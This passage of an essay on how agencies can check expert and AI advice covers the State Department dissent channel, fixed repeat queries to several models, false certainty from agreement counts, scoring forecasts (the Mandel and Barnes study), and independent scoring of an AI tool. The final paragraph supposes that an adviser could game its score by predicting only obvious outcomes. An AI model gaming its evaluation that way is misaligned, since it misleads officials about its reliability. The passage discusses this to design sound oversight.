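Since the early 1970s, the US State Department has had a "dissent channel" through which diplomats can send objections to its senior leaders, who don't have to accept them. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats used it to oppose President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

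Independent repeat queries can remedy selective asking only if staff fix the questions and their number in advance and report every answer. Staff could ask for the best case for and against the threshold curve in separate sessions, and use more than one model to reduce the correlation between answers. No agency seems to have published a trial of this, so its effect on officials' decisions is unknown. It could also create false certainty. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* raises the possibility that people who stop overtrusting an answer will overtrust its stated uncertainty instead. An administrator might take "four out of five queries agreed" to mean an 80% chance of being right, even though the answers shared the same mistake.

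Scoring forecasts against outcomes penalises exaggeration. In a study published in 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident. The study is evidence that a government can score its analysts' forecasts and that expert staff don't always exaggerate. It doesn't show that scoring improved the analysts' forecasting, because there was no comparison group.

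Many regulatory claims, such as how many cancers a limit will prevent, can't be scored in time, but an agency can score smaller predictions, such as what new fans will cost, how many workshops will miss the deadline, or whether the next study will find liver damage at 5 ppm. It can also test an AI tool on hundreds of old questions in a day, more than any human adviser would have time to answer, although some of the answers may have been in its training text. An office independent of the adviser should do the scoring. Otherwise, the adviser's easiest way to improve its score is to predict only what everyone already knows.
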